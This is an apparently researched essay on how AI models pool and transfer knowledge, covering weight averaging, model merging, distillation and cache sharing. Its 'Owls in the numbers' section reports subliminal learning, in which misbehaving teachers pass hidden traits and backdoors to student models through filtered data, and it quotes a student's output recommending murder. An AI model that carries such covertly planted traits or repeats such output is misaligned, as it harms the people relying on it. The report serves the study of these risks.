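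Once the copies have trained apart for more than one step, their average is no longer what training on all the data would produce. If the two one-weight copies train alone until their errors vanish, one ends at *w* = 3 and the other at *w* = 5. Their average is 4, where the squared errors on the two examples add up to 5. Training on both examples would give *w* = 3.4, where the squared errors add up to 3.2. The plain average misses this value because it counts both copies equally, although moving *w* the same distance from each copy's best value raises the squared error four times as much for the copy with the larger input. If the copies averaged after every small step, they would reach 3.4. The longer they wait between averages, the closer they end up to 4.

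Only experiments can settle how much this matters for language models, and researchers at Google have run many. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) train each copy alone for a set number of steps and then average the copies' weight changes, as in the formula behind Hinton's abstracts. DiLoCo treats the average as a gradient and adds momentum, a fraction of the movement from earlier rounds, rather than simply adding the average to the old weights. Changes that recur from round to round therefore build up. With eight copies, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

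Charles and colleagues then measured how much worse models perform when their copies train apart, and how this depends on the size of the model and the number of copies. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text it has not seen. They averaged the copies every 30 steps.

| Weights | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
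|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not reported |

With eight copies, the loss is 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo does slightly better than ordinary training with two copies, but it does just as well with one, so the gain doesn't come from pooling. It seems to come from the momentum step. Comparing several copies with one is therefore a fairer measure of how much separation hurts training. At 10 billion weights, the loss is about half a percent higher with four copies than with one.

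Waiting longer between averages raised the loss further, but by less for larger models. Less frequent averaging also greatly reduces communication. In the simulation of the 405-billion-weight model, averaging every 300 steps cut the required connection speed from 126.5 gigabits a second to 0.7, a speed many offices have.

The original DiLoCo still made every copy wait for the slowest. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) had copies exchange their weights a fragment at a time while training continued. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removed the waiting. Each group of processors trains at its own pace, and a central program combines whatever fragments have arrived and sends the result back. The team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed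 about every 26 seconds. Even with software that could carry on without the failed chips, ordinary training used only 58 percent of the cluster's time for useful work, compared with 88 percent for training in eight separate groups. The resulting models, with 5 billion weights, were about equally good. Those from ordinary training averaged 69.7 percent on text tests and 59.4 percent on image tests, compared with 69.8 and 58.6 percent for those trained in eight groups.

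In a further experiment, using a mix of faster and slower chips, the team found that scores fell when too few copies contributed to each average. When the central program updated the weights as soon as any one group reported, the average score on image tests was 25.7 percent, compared with 37.6 percent when it waited for all eight groups. Waiting just long enough for several groups to report brought the score back up to 37.0 percent.

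These results support Hinton's claim for copies that keep in regular contact. But they come from the company that developed the method, and from models of at most 10 billion weights, a hundredth the size of his example. The copies also learned mostly the same thing, because each read a different portion of the same kind of material. Douillard and colleagues report that DiLoCo tolerates differences between the copies' data, but in Hinton's example of the thousand students, each takes a different course.

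### Two perfect networks with a useless average

Copies that start from different weights can fail to combine even when they have learned the same task perfectly. A common kind of unit applies a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Two such units are enough to build a network whose output equals its input, because *x* = relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*). An input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3.

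Nothing determines which unit handles the positive numbers. Suppose it is unit 1 in network A and unit 2 in network B:

| | Unit 1, weight in | Unit 1, weight out | Unit 2, weight in | Unit 2, weight out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Network B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right answer for every input. Their average outputs 0 whatever the input.

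Large networks can arrange the same knowledge in far more ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that the units of a simple network with three layers of 512 units can be put in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ different orders without changing what the network does. For comparison, the paper puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at 10⁸². Training from random weights arrives at one of these orders by chance, so two separate runs almost never produce the same order.

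Copies that start from the same weights mostly avoid the problem. Unit 1 usually ends up doing a similar job in both copies, so averaging combines two versions of one unit. McMahan and colleagues tested this on networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged the weights. When the networks had started from different random weights, the average was worse than either network. When they had started from the same random weights, the average benefited from both sets of images and had a much lower loss on the full collection than either network.

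Ainsworth and colleagues tried to rescue the harder case by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. In the small example this means swapping the two units of network B, which turns it into network A. In a real network, no two units match exactly. One of their methods pairs units that respond similarly to the same data, and another pairs units with similar weights. Finding the best order for all layers at once is too hard for any known fast method, so the weight-matching program improves a layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds or minutes. (A third method learns the order by further training, which works best but costs far more.)

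This worked for two separately trained networks that sort small color photographs into ten classes. After one network's units were reordered, the loss anywhere on the line between the two sets of weights was no higher than at the ends. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reordering reduced but did not remove the rise in loss between the two. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged networks trained on different data, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original but was not more accurate. Independently trained models with the same layout are therefore more compatible than they look, at least for image recognition. But reordering units cannot help with two models whose layouts differ, as those of competing companies normally do.

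Realignment gets harder with more than two networks. The original procedure repeatedly reorders one network to match the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of networks that do not yet match can perform very badly, which makes it a poor target. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs instead, so that eight become four, then two, then one, though this takes more computation.

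### Merging specialists

Many developers start from the same published language model and train it further for different purposes, such as programming or medicine. Because the resulting specialist models share a starting point, developers may try to combine them into one, which is called model merging. Unlike the copies in DiLoCo, the specialist models exchange no updates during training, and nobody trains the merged model afterwards to repair the damage caused by merging.

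Task arithmetic, one of the simplest merging methods, subtracts the original weights *W* from each specialist's weights to get that specialist's changes, τ₁ to τₙ. The merged model has the weights *W* + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ). With λ = 1/*n* this is plain averaging, which dilutes a skill that only one specialist has. A larger λ preserves more of each change but makes the changes more likely to interfere with one another.

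TIES is meant to reduce that interference. It first discards each specialist's smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If three specialists change a weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4, a plain average gives +0.2, while TIES gives +0.5 because it drops the −0.4 that the third specialist needed.

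*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to 12 specialist models and found that the results of task arithmetic improved as the number rose. The merged models often beat both the original model and the best specialist at general tasks. Their weights stayed very close to the original model's. Methods that moved further away did worse, which the study attributes to forgetting. Better general ability does not show that a merged model kept everything the specialists had learned.

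*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a formula to the gains. For models of size *N*, the expected loss after merging *k* specialists is

*L*∞(*N*) + *A*(*N*)/(*k* + *b*),

where *L*∞ is a floor that no number of specialists gets below, *A* sets how much there is to gain, and *b* is a small correction. If *b* is 0, the distance to the floor halves with the second specialist and is down to a fifth with the fifth. The next five specialists remove only another tenth of the original distance. Larger models have a lower floor and need fewer specialists to get near it. On this evidence, merging a thousand specialists would bring little more than merging ten. In Hinton's example, by contrast, the thousandth student contributes a whole course.

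The formula describes an average over random choices of specialists, which can hide combinations that fail badly. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that certain combinations of tasks caused huge losses of performance with every merging method they tried. The failures correlated with differences in how the specialists represented their inputs internally, and had little to do with the conflicts between weight changes that TIES tries to resolve. If that finding holds up, better ways of resolving conflicts over individual weights will not prevent these failures.

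Merging robot-control models can make them fail completely. *MergeVLA* (2025) describes an attempt to merge four specialist versions of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Each version had trained on a different set of tasks. The researchers merged some of the 32 blocks in the model's language component, starting with the first, kept the rest from one specialist, and tested the result on that specialist's tasks. The robot still succeeded about 80 percent of the time with up to 8 merged blocks, but always failed with more than 21. The researchers attribute this to the specialists differing most in the later blocks.

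According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), merged models keep their skills best when the specialists are of similar size and their tasks are related. They do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge and on tests where the model has to write an answer rather than choose one. This is a problem for the popular version of the premise, in which Hinton's students share facts from unrelated courses.

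### The 102 agents

The experiment closest to Hinton's thousand students took place at the University of Southern California. In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled 102 image-recognition tasks, such as naming flowers, rooms or car models, with a total of 5,033 classes and more than two million training images. Several agents learned different tasks in parallel and sent one another what they had learned. At the end, each agent could do all 102 tasks.

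Every agent had the same pretrained image network of 22.9 million weights, which stayed frozen. For each task, an agent trained only a small module on top, which turned the network's 2,048 output numbers into scores for the classes in that task. In some versions, the module also contained small adjustments to the units of the frozen network. The agent sent this module to all the others, along with either a statistical summary of its training images or five sample images per class. The receivers stored everything they got instead of averaging weights.

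When a new image arrives, the agent compares it with the stored summaries, guesses which task it belongs to, and runs the module for that task. The other agents receive an exact copy of one agent's flower module, so its knowledge of flowers reaches them intact. Errors come from guessing the wrong task. After 102 tasks, the better guessing method picked the right task for 87 percent of test images, and the agents named the right class for 67 to 72 percent, depending on the version.

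The transfer required little data. In the most compact version, an agent sent 813 kilobytes per task, less than a hundredth of the size of the whole network. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reported that 102 agents with one task each finished 101.5 times faster than one agent learning everything. The paper gives detailed figures for 51 agents with two tasks each, and communication reduced their speedup by a similarly small amount.

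This is a success for machine sharing, but it is closer to copying than to pooling. The agents end up with a library of modules and an index. Nothing in the flower module improves the module for rooms, and no agent has a single network that has learned both. Ge and colleagues tested whether old modules could give new ones a head start. In one trial, an agent learned to recognize indoor scenes from three images per class. It reached 71 percent accuracy when it started from stored weights for similar classes, compared with 52 percent from a random start. In another trial, on office and household products, the head start made no difference with three images per class.

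It is also unclear how large the library can get. Laurent Itti, who led the work, told USC Viterbi that the approach could grow to "thousands or millions of tasks". In the paper, the accuracy of the guesses falls steadily as tasks are added, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at 800 tasks for one method and 978 for the other. Ge and colleagues think 500 tasks is currently realistic, and that more detailed summaries might allow more. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024), which Itti and Ge co-wrote, includes the same difficulty among its open problems. If millions of agents learn millions of tasks, each agent needs a way to tell which of the others' knowledge is relevant to it.

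### What deployed systems do

All these copies were in training. A finished chatbot's weights normally stay fixed. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that what a user explains to the chatbot is therefore lost in the next conversation, even to the same copy, unless the system keeps notes. If the developer later trains on the conversations, what users explained can reach every copy, but only with the next release and only if the training picks it up.

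Soltoggio and colleagues note that companies already use federated learning, partly to comply with privacy rules. Federated learning is pooling in Hinton's sense, though most systems use it to improve one central model at a single task.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, comes closest to continuous pooling from users. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. In September 2025 the company explained that it releases a version of Tab, trains it on these responses and releases the next version, a cycle that took about two hours. In its example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If a programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by suggesting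 an edit only when *p* is above 0.25. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. In March 2026 it described similar training for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, with new versions as often as every five hours.

So experience from many users can change a commercial model within hours. But the copies that serve programmers only supply records and do not learn from them. A central training run learns from all the records at once, and the company then copies the new weights to its servers. This method suits some lessons much better than others. Tab handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, which is plenty for learning when programmers want to be left alone, but a clever trick that one programmer used once is a single record among these and will hardly affect the weights. Programmers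 also judge each Tab suggestion immediately, while someone who takes a chatbot's medical or legal advice may not find out for months whether it was good.

Frequent retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what the network learned before. The loss can be severe even with established methods for preventing it. For comparison in the experiment with the 102 tasks, Ge and colleagues used such methods to train single networks on the tasks one after another. One method, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, achieved an average accuracy of only 9 percent, even though the researchers told the network which task each test image came from. Another, which stored ten images per class and kept retraining the network on them, reached 35 percent.

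Those networks were small by current standards, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field drew the wrong lesson from such tests. Networks forget less when they are larger or have already trained on a broad range of material. Language models are good evidence for this. Developers train them in several stages on very different data, from web pages to graded exercises, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Developers can also limit forgetting with fairly ordinary measures, such as penalizing a model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

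The post argues that current models are weakest at building on what they have learned. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster and may understand the old ones better for it. A language model can often learn a new task from examples in its prompt, but there is no general method for making that learning last beyond the conversation. Researchers have tried having models write out the consequences of new information and then training on that text. They have also tried training a model to answer without a document as it did with the document in its prompt. The post leaves open whether a combination of such methods would be enough. One obstacle is that updating a large model often, or differently for each user, is expensive. The post also cautions that AI may not need continual learning for any particular goal, because a system that learns a new field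 less efficiently than a mathematician can still produce new results in it.

For now, many systems rely instead on notes that agents keep between sessions, which the program adds to the prompt when they are relevant. A developer can give every copy access to the same notes, so that a discovery by one is available to all within seconds. But the weights do not change, so each copy has to reread the notes whenever it needs them, and the prompt has limited room. Copies that share knowledge this way are using language, the slow method that Hinton attributes to people, although the copies read much faster than people do.

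## Passing knowledge between different models

Copies of one model can exchange weights, but models of different designs cannot. One model might represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and another as a list of 5,120, so the tables of weights that process these lists have different shapes. The models may also divide text differently, with "unhappiness" as one token in the first and three in the second. Even when the shapes match, a weight's position is a poor guide to its function, as with the two perfect networks whose average always output 0.

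Different models can share knowledge only in a form that both can process, which usually means text. Hinton now presents this as the slow way to share knowledge, but he helped to develop it for machines. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) suggested that a "conceptual block" had held the approach back. Researchers tended to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which made it hard to see how a network of another shape could know the same things. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean instead treated knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, a student network that gives its teacher's output for every input has the teacher's knowledge, whatever its own weights are.

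### Distillation step by step

Suppose the teacher is a large image network and the student a small one. The developer collects a set of images, which need no labels, and runs the teacher on each. For every class, the teacher calculates a raw score *z*, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1 for a classifier. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake for a carrot. With invented logits of 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities are:

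| Class | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% |

The student processes the same picture at the same temperature and produces its own probabilities *q*ᵢ. Its loss is the cross-entropy −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ. The slope of this loss with respect to each of the student's logits is (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/*T*, so training raises the logits whose probabilities are too low and lowers those whose probabilities are too high. It does this by adjusting the student's weights through backpropagation, then repeats the procedure with the next picture. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

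The higher temperature matters because of the wrong answers. A student that confused the chances of "truck" and "carrot" would be off by only a quarter of a percentage point at *T* = 1, and training would hardly correct it. At *T* = 5 it would be off by more than 11 points. If the developer knows the right labels, a second term in the loss can reward the student for predicting them:

loss = λ*T*² · (cross-entropy with the teacher) + (1 − λ) · (cross-entropy with the label)

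The factor *T*² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when they gave the label much less weight than the teacher's output.

A label identifies a picture only as a BMW, while the teacher's probabilities also show that BMWs look more like trucks than like vegetables, so the student learns about three classes from one picture. The probabilities also show which images are hard to classify. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that when a teacher gives several classes high probabilities, the image probably lies close to the boundary between them.

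In one experiment in the 2015 paper, the researchers distilled a network that recognizes handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned to recognize 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits, which reflected how much each image resembled a 3. At first it got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because a single number, an adjustable offset, made it answer "3" too rarely. When the researchers corrected the offset by hand, only 14 mistakes on threes remained. They chose the correction that worked best on the test itself, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

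A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step, so a teacher model can provide about 100,000 probabilities for every token of text. A developer distilling its own models can use all of them. An outsider who questions a chatbot normally gets only the chosen words, and even the full probabilities would be hard to use if the student model split text into tokens differently. Outsiders can still train a student to predict the teacher's written answers, but each token then provides much less information.

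### What the student misses

In the experiment with all ten digits, the large teacher made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher. The 2015 paper reports a similar result for speech recognition. Averaging the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy on short stretches of sound from 58.9 to 61.1 percent, and a single network that learned from those ten reached 60.8 percent.

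These results come close to lossless transfer, in which the receiver can do everything the sender could and keeps all its earlier abilities. But total scores cannot establish that a transfer was lossless, because some of the student's 74 errors may be on images that the teacher got right, and a rare skill could disappear without changing the total much.

The best measurements for language models come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by researchers at Apple and Oxford. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text:

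*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *c* · (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

Here *L*ₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* is the student's size and *D* is the number of tokens in its distillation training. *A*, *B* and the exponents are constants. The factor *c* depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training. A larger student or more training shrinks the second term, so an ideal student would match its teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training affect the result only through *L*ₜ.

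A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Lowering *L*ₜ also raises *c*, because a very good teacher is harder for a small model to imitate. If the teacher's loss falls from 2.5 to 2.3 while the second term grows from 0.1 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.6 to 2.65. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues also measured how far the student's probabilities were from the teacher's. The distance grew with the teacher's quality in every case, even while the student was still improving, so the most capable models are the hardest to copy faithfully in this way.

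In some runs the student did better than its teacher. The formula cannot reproduce those cases exactly because it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, but its predictions were generally within about 1 percent of the measurements. Ordinary training also worked as well as distillation once the student had enough data or computing power, so distillation mainly helps the student reach the same performance sooner. Training a teacher just to produce one student takes more computing power than training the student directly. If the teacher already exists, or will have many students, distillation can take much less.

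These experiments tested transfer between models under favorable conditions. All the models belonged to one family of designs, the students saw the teacher's probabilities for every token, and the students were tested on general prediction of English web text. Transfer between models from rival companies has none of these advantages.

### Owls in the numbers

Students can also learn things from a teacher that nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an extreme case they called subliminal learning, in work published in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had it generate number sequences. After filtering out anything that could refer to animals, they used the remaining numbers to train a student, which was the same model without the instruction. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026),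 the student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

Cloud and colleagues also used teachers they had trained to misbehave. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but MeteoWeb reports that students of these teachers still recommended violence or crime. The headline of Hughes (2026) in *Live Science* quotes an example, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

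The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning that they started from the same weights. A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, that both start at 0 shows why this matters. The model's enthusiasm for owls is *u* + *v*, and when asked for a number, it outputs *u*. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1 and its enthusiasm to 0.2, but also unintentionally changes its number from 0 to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only on the number. Matching the teacher raises the student's *u* to 0.1, which also raises its enthusiasm for owls to 0.1. In a student of a different design, enthusiasm might be *v* − *u*, so learning the same number would make that student dislike owls.

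Large networks that start from different random weights differ in the same way as these two students, even if they share a layout.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single small training step, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar case. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let *J* be a table of how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. One step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size and *J*ᵀ is the table with rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

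Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or stays where it is if the teacher's change has no visible effect on these outputs. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step towards some trait, the student's step cannot take it further from that trait. This holds whatever the inputs are about. But the proof uses the same table *J* for both models, which is correct only if they start from identical or almost identical weights.

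The proof does not cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognize digits using the ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Although the student was never trained on images of digits, it recognized 55 percent of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

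The student's training steps were almost unrelated to learning digits. The student's training gradient and the gradient for learning digits had an average similarity of 0.0075, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). But this small overlap was positive on 78 percent of the steps, and its effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, the student matched the three outputs just as well but recognized only 10 percent of the digits.

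Even when a teacher and student share a starting point, how much of the teacher's hidden change passes to the student depends on how much of it shows in the outputs the student imitates. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The students learned only from the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow simple network picked up about 40 percent of the confusion, wider ones picked up less, and networks of the kind most common in image recognition picked up almost none. Simulated quantum networks picked up nearly all of the confusion.

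### How robust the effect is in language models

The evidence for language models is messier. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets the size of this addition. In their experiments, traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training could change every weight.

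The wording of the prompt mattered as well. In one trial with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the student learned from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50 percent when given the same standard instructions as in training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.", and in 13 percent without those instructions.

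Calling subliminal learning in general an artifact of LoRA goes too far, since the digit experiment did not use LoRA. The description may be about right for language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied two open models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* and also found that traits passed only with LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its customers' training runs work, so it is unclear whether those results depended on LoRA.

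Results also differ for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the model chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number sequences and tuned the training settings for each model, which might account for the difference. If so, a developer who sees no transfer cannot conclude that the model is immune.

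Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers are faintly related in meaning to the traits. For example, a model that loved cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Noise should blur any meaningful connection between cats and nines, but it made the traits pass more strongly, by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the traits pass through accidental connections, which only models with the same history share. It would also explain why filtering the numbers for suspicious content doesn't help.

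The trait keeps its meaning when it passes to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquired similar traits along with the intended one. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both findings. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. An instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list, a steering vector, to the activations. This makes the model talk about cats, but it also shifts the numbers the model writes in ways unrelated to cats. A student with the same base model can reproduce those shifts by learning nearly the same vector, and so acquires the love of cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

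Backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a secret trigger, can pass in the same hidden way, according to the survey of earlier work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Developers are most exposed when they train a new model on the outputs of an older one with the same base, a common practice within a company. A rival that uses a different base model is mostly safe from this hidden transfer, but its student model will still learn whatever the teacher's text openly expresses.

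### Sending activations instead of words

Two models running in the same data center can communicate without words. As a language model processes text, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to refer back to that token later. The program stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way to convert one model's cache into a form that a second model can use and merge it with the second model's own cache. According to the paper, pairs of models performed better and more efficiently on a range of tasks this way than by exchanging text.

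A cache holds far more data than the text it came from. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes, or about a million bits, per token. The token is one of about 128,000 possible tokens, so it conveys at most 17 bits. As with Hinton's figures for pooling, the number of bits is a poor measure of knowledge, because a computer can recalculate the whole cache from the text and the sender's weights.

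The receiver benefits from the sender's processing, which can pass on some of the sender's knowledge. Nief and colleagues note that when a model processes the name of a person or place, its early layers tend to add facts about that person or place to the activations. A cache for the words "Marie Curie" might therefore contain information about radium, even if the text does not mention it.

Cache sharing transfers only what the sender computes about the text at hand. It does not change the receiver's weights, so the receiver retains nothing from the cache once the program deletes it. A shared cache is like the shared notes that agents keep, except that people cannot read it.

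Converting knowledge from one model's format to another's depends on how similarly the two models represent the same things. Suppose one model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A counterclockwise quarter turn converts both words. If the same turn worked for every other word, engineers could find it from a few examples and then convert the rest. If each word needed its own rule, the converter would have to be nearly as complicated as the models.

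Blank and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two models of similar size from different developers. For each of ten traits, such as loving cats or being happy, they calculated a steering vector for each model. They then measured whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text that either model had written with that trait. The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text but helped much less with the other model's. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences and made no difference for Qwen's text in which the trait was obvious. When both models were versions of OLMo, their vectors helped them predict each other's text in every setting.

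This test shows that models with a common origin are much more alike internally than models built separately. It used no converter, so it does not show how well one could work. To extend Hinton's fast sharing to models from different companies, engineers will probably have to build a converter for each pair. Training one model on another's text requires no access to the other model's internals, and companies already do it on a large scale.

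### Distillation between companies

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic based the accusation on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Investigators can use such evidence to identify who sent the requests, but not to measure how much the companies' models learned from the answers.

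OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. According to the letter, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Chinese developers had moved beyond simply collecting a model's written reasoning and now combined model outputs with large-scale data cleaning and further training on which answers people would prefer. If that is right, the finished models are more than imitations, and even their developers would find it hard to say which abilities came from the teacher model.

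By September, Anthropic's allegations had grown to cover seven companies, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to an operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. Some of the companies had allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also made an accusation that month, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claim that copying from American models is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. Tom's Hardware reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)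 that China has rejected the claims.

The agencies put the amount of copied text at "billions of tokens". Ten billion tokens at 17 bits each would come to at most 170 billion bits, about 1 percent of the size of Hinton's trillion-weight model. If so little text helped the accused companies as much as the agencies claim, counting bits greatly underestimates what a well-prepared student model can learn from a teacher's answers. The students were already large language models, and the companies could direct their questions at the skills those models lacked.

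Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. This is plausible because a company that collects Claude's answers about programming gets few examples of Claude refusing harmful requests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, as does every company that has accused others of illicit distillation.

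Critics answer that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly notes. Tom's Hardware also cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce early training data for its own model, Inkling.

Developers can make this kind of copying harder. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. This is the company's own estimate and would be difficult for outsiders to check. According to Tom's Hardware, some buyers avoid the company's systems altogether by buying records of conversations that other people have had through legitimate accounts.

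## How human learning and teaching compare

People cannot copy what they have learned into another brain, so they teach one another through language. Hinton's third premise is that this is far slower than the way copies of a model can share knowledge. He measures the difference in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. Hinton compares the 100 or so bits in a spoken sentence with the trillion bits that copies of a trillion-weight model exchange. "It's really no competition," he concludes in a talk summarized in *Geoffrey Hinton*.

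### How fast people talk

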